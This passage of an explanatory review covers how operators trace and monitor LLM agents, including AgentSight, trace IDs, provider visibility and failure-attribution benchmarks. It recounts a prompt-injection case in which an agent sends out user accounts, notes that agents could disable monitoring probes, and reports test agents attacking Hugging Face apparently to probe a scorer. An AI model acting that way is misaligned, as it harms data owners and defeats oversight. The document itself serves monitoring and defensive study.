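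If the model writes a script that names `claims.csv`, and 80 milliseconds later a new process under the harness opens that file, all three signals agree. But the script might spend four seconds on a download and then open `customers.db`, having assembled the file name from fragments. The event then falls outside the time window, and the file name appears nowhere in the response. Ancestry still ties the event to the agent, and the process tree may identify the script, but the match is harder to make if the agent is running several scripts at once.

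Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they don't report how often the matching is right. An operator should therefore treat matches as tentative until they have checked some by hand.

### Overhead and case studies

To measure the slowdown, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without.

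| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claim of a slowdown of less than 3 per cent is based on the average, which is 2.9 per cent, but the slowdown for code writing was more than 3 per cent. Model response times vary from run to run, so three runs per condition are too few to measure such small differences well. The table also omits the overhead of the observer model, which has to read a log for every run it assesses.

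Zheng and colleagues then tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the page visit to the outgoing data. The observer gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the task.

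In the second case, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments. The observer found the loop, but a harness log that records arguments and errors would have been enough. In the third case, six coding agents worked on one repository, and some lost time waiting for files that others had locked. This case is better evidence for the value of system records, because a file lock might not appear in any agent's messages or tool calls.

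These cases show that AgentSight can find such problems, but not how often it makes mistakes. Zheng and colleagues report no set of harmless runs, so we can't calculate how often the observer would raise a false alarm. That rate would matter more to the shop, where nearly all runs are honest, than the detection of one planted attack.

### Machines the operator does not control

AgentSight needs administrator rights on the machine where the agent runs. Operators don't have these rights if they rent the agent from a vendor, or if their cloud service runs their code without giving them access to the underlying machine.

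Even with those rights, AgentSight can record only what passes through the shop's own machine. When the harness calls the courier's tracking tool, AgentSight can record the connection and the text sent in both directions, but not which database the courier's server consulted. It also can't observe the provider running a web search or a script on its own servers, because the shop's kernel handles none of that work. Reasoning that the provider has encrypted remains unreadable, because AgentSight gets around only the encryption that protects the connection.

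Some gaps can occur on the shop's own machine. A program that contains its own encryption code, instead of calling a shared library, would need a different probe. An agent with administrator rights could presumably switch the probes off, although Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel and network boundaries as tamper-proof.

### Passing a trace identifier

An operator can join records with a simple search if every program that handles a request writes the same trace identifier in its log. When two logs have no identifier in common, the operator has to match their records by time and content.

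This is easiest inside a single program. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a logging framework for agents written in Python. (It has no connection with the method of the same name that identifies models by their tool calls.) The framework replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper, which runs the original method and logs its start and its completion or failure. It produces three kinds of record:

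- operational records, which cover method calls, their duration and a summary of their results;
- cognitive records, which cover prompts, replies, plans and any reasoning the model returned;
- contextual records, which cover requests to websites, databases and other outside systems.

All three records carry a trace ID and a span ID. The shop could search for one trace ID and retrieve the model's plan to check order 4417, the method call that followed and the database query that fetched the order. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that the overhead is minimal, but they report no experiments. The wrapper can also affect the agent. If a reply contains a marked reasoning segment, the wrapper logs the segment and removes it before passing the reply to the rest of the program.

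Between programs, the caller has to send the identifier along with the request. The usual format for web requests is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. If the harness calls the courier during the coffee machine refund, it could add this line to its request:

```
traceparent: 00-5b8efff798038103d269b633813fc60c-7c1d20f3a94be856-01
```

The line contains the format's version, the trace ID of the whole refund, the ID of the harness's span for this call, and a flag showing whether the harness is recording the trace. The courier's server reads the line, starts its own span with the same trace ID, and records the harness's span ID as the parent. If the server then calls a warehouse database, it sends the same trace ID with its own span ID. Software that later collects the spans can group them by trace ID and use the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree.

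Each party decides for itself whether to take part:

| What the courier does with the identifier | What the shop can join |
|---|---|
| Uses it and shares its spans | The courier's steps appear in the shop's trace |
| Uses it but keeps its spans private | Nothing directly, but the courier can look up the refund if the shop sends the trace ID |
| Forwards it without recording a span | Later services' spans, with a gap where the courier's should be |
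| Drops it | Nothing by identifier, for the courier or any service it calls |

If the courier drops the identifier, its server will probably start a new trace under a new ID, and a search for the shop's trace ID won't find the courier's records. The shop and the courier have to match their logs by time and content. If the courier receives 20 requests a second and the two clocks may differ by half a second in either direction, about 20 requests could be the right one. The parcel number would probably narrow these down to one, unless the harness sent the request twice.

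A matching trace ID is weaker evidence than a signature because any party that has received the ID can attach it to an unrelated request, by mistake or on purpose.

### Logs that stop between agents

Teams of agents often lose the identifier even when one company runs them all. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which agents help engineers query and chart monitoring data. An orchestrator splits each request and sends the parts to specialised agents over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for passing tasks between agents. Each agent logs its model and tool calls in a separate file, so to follow one request, an engineer has to join the files of all the agents that handled it. Siddharth and colleagues write that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers do this directly.

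Only five of the system's six agents start the logging software. The sixth, which works out how to read new data sources, takes part in the cost-analysis workflow. An engineer who joined the five log files would find the tasks before and after the sixth agent's step, but no record from that agent of its own work.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found the same weakness across the field. Most logging systems record an agent's own model and tool calls, but they less consistently record how one agent's work connects to another's. To preserve that connection, a log has to identify the sender, the receiver and the task passed between them. The two agents' separate activity logs may contain none of this.

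The survey also found that most systems collect records from inside the agent's software. A smaller group, including AgentSight, collects them at a boundary outside that software, and very few systems do both. The shop would benefit from both kinds of record, because the harness can attach the order number and the trace ID to a tool call, while the kernel can record what a script did after the harness started it.

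### What the provider can see

A provider receives requests from thousands of operators, but its record is still limited, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. It could study whole sessions only in its own product, Claude Code.

Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so its researchers had Claude classify each tool call separately, using the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. For the refund agent, this context could include the customer's complaint, the order record and the request to call `issue_refund`. Anthropic could not follow the run beyond that call or determine whether a customer's harness had carried it out. For example, the study says financial trades that Claude orders may be real or part of a simulation.

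This limits what Anthropic's figures can show. Anthropic found that 73 per cent of the tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way and that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But the estimates can also miss human involvement, because an operator's staff may review the agent's work later without the provider receiving any record of it. If the shop's harness held every payment for approval, the request a classifier reads might contain no sign of it.

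Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. If a coding agent makes 200 tool calls per task, a refund agent makes three, and both complete the same number of tasks, the coding agent would supply about 98.5 per cent of the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, but each field's share of tasks or customers could be very different from its share of calls.

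Anthropic can link the requests in Claude Code, so it could measure how long the agent worked in each turn before it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic couldn't calculate these durations for the API customers because it couldn't tell which requests belonged to the same run.

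The sessions all come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, so they are a poor guide to customer service agents. A later Anthropic study, also of Claude Code, covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

For a single refund, the provider and the shop hold different parts of the record. The provider has the final prompt and the raw reasoning, if it keeps them, and the shop knows whether the payment went through.

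### Investigating an incident across two companies

An incident in July 2026 also involved records at more than one company. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents it had been running in a test had likely carried it out. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

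METR reported that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators can count messages and participants from such a record, but they have to interpret it to infer motive. METR concluded that the agents *seemed* to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents' messages and reasoning can support that conclusion but can't prove it, because they are model output.

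### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and significant changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates. The company that puts the system on the market and the organisation that uses it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the required contents include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

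An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act doesn't require a common trace identifier, so two companies could each keep the required logs and still find them hard to join.

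### Naming the agent and step that caused a failure

Even if the shop has joined its records and has the whole run in order, it still has to decide where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents trying to answer difficult research questions.

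In this study, a decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed those cases with the others.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error in a log. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly asked it which half of the remaining log contained the error. The table gives the average over two types of agent team, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

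| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log was the most accurate at finding the agent, but it was the least accurate at finding the step and did worse than guessing. The best result for steps, 14.2 per cent, was less than three percentage points better than guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

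Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map how the steps depend on each other, for example when a tool result answers a request or a later step uses a number from an earlier one. The model then marks suspicious steps and traces their sources and effects through the map. Finally, it chooses the step that, if corrected, would most likely have made the run succeed.

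In one run from Who&When, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A web agent fetched the correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong answer to step 16, as the experts had.

The next table compares DeFA with three other methods, all using the model GLM-5.2. ErrorProbe is an earlier system that works backwards from visible symptoms. In the last column, answers up to three steps from the right one also count as correct.

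| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The rise from 14.2 to 52.7 per cent is partly due to the newer model, since reading the log one step at a time now finds the right step in 27.2 per cent of runs. Most of the remaining improvement probably comes from the method. But an engineer who only needs to know roughly where to look gains little from DeFA. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the right one slightly more often than DeFA (72.8 against 69.0 per cent).

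### How much the missing inputs matter

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, then removed parts of those records to measure the effect. "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' settings and the design of the system.

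| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is direct evidence for saving the exact context of every call. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step helped less, raising the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent.

Those figures also depend on giving the method the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the share of correct steps fell from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent. A shop investigating a disputed refund may not know the correct answer at the start.

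### Planted errors and disagreements about blame

Higher scores on other benchmarks should be interpreted with some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, made by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed, so the location of each error is known. On 300 of these runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time, but simply reading the whole log found it 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 17.9 per cent on the natural failures in Who&When.

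Planted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on Who&When Pro's labels had learned to look for the point where the reasoning of one agent framework, ALFAgent, stopped. These models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but adding task-related reasoning after that point cut their accuracy by up to 99 points. An operator who buys a diagnostic tool should ask whether its accuracy was measured on natural failures.

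With natural failures, people have to supply the labels, and they don't always agree. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.91 on customer service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120. The refund agent's runs resemble the customer service runs, so the shop's staff would have a better chance of agreeing on a cause than a team maintaining a coding agent.

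People may also disagree because they assign responsibility by different rules. Suppose one agent misreads the price of the coffee machine and recommends a refund of 192 dollars, and the supervising agent that should check the amount approves it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is the misreading, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the wrong payment. Chen and colleagues would blame the supervisor, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the run could still have recovered until the supervisor missed the mistake. Both answers are consistent with the same complete log, so the shop has to choose a rule before it can count how often a diagnostic tool is right.

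A tool that is often wrong about single runs may still be useful across many. On runs from one team of five agents, all three of Zhang and colleagues' original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A shop with a few hundred failed refunds could use such totals to decide which agent to examine first. It should still check a sample by hand, because a tool that is biased toward one agent will produce clear but wrong totals.
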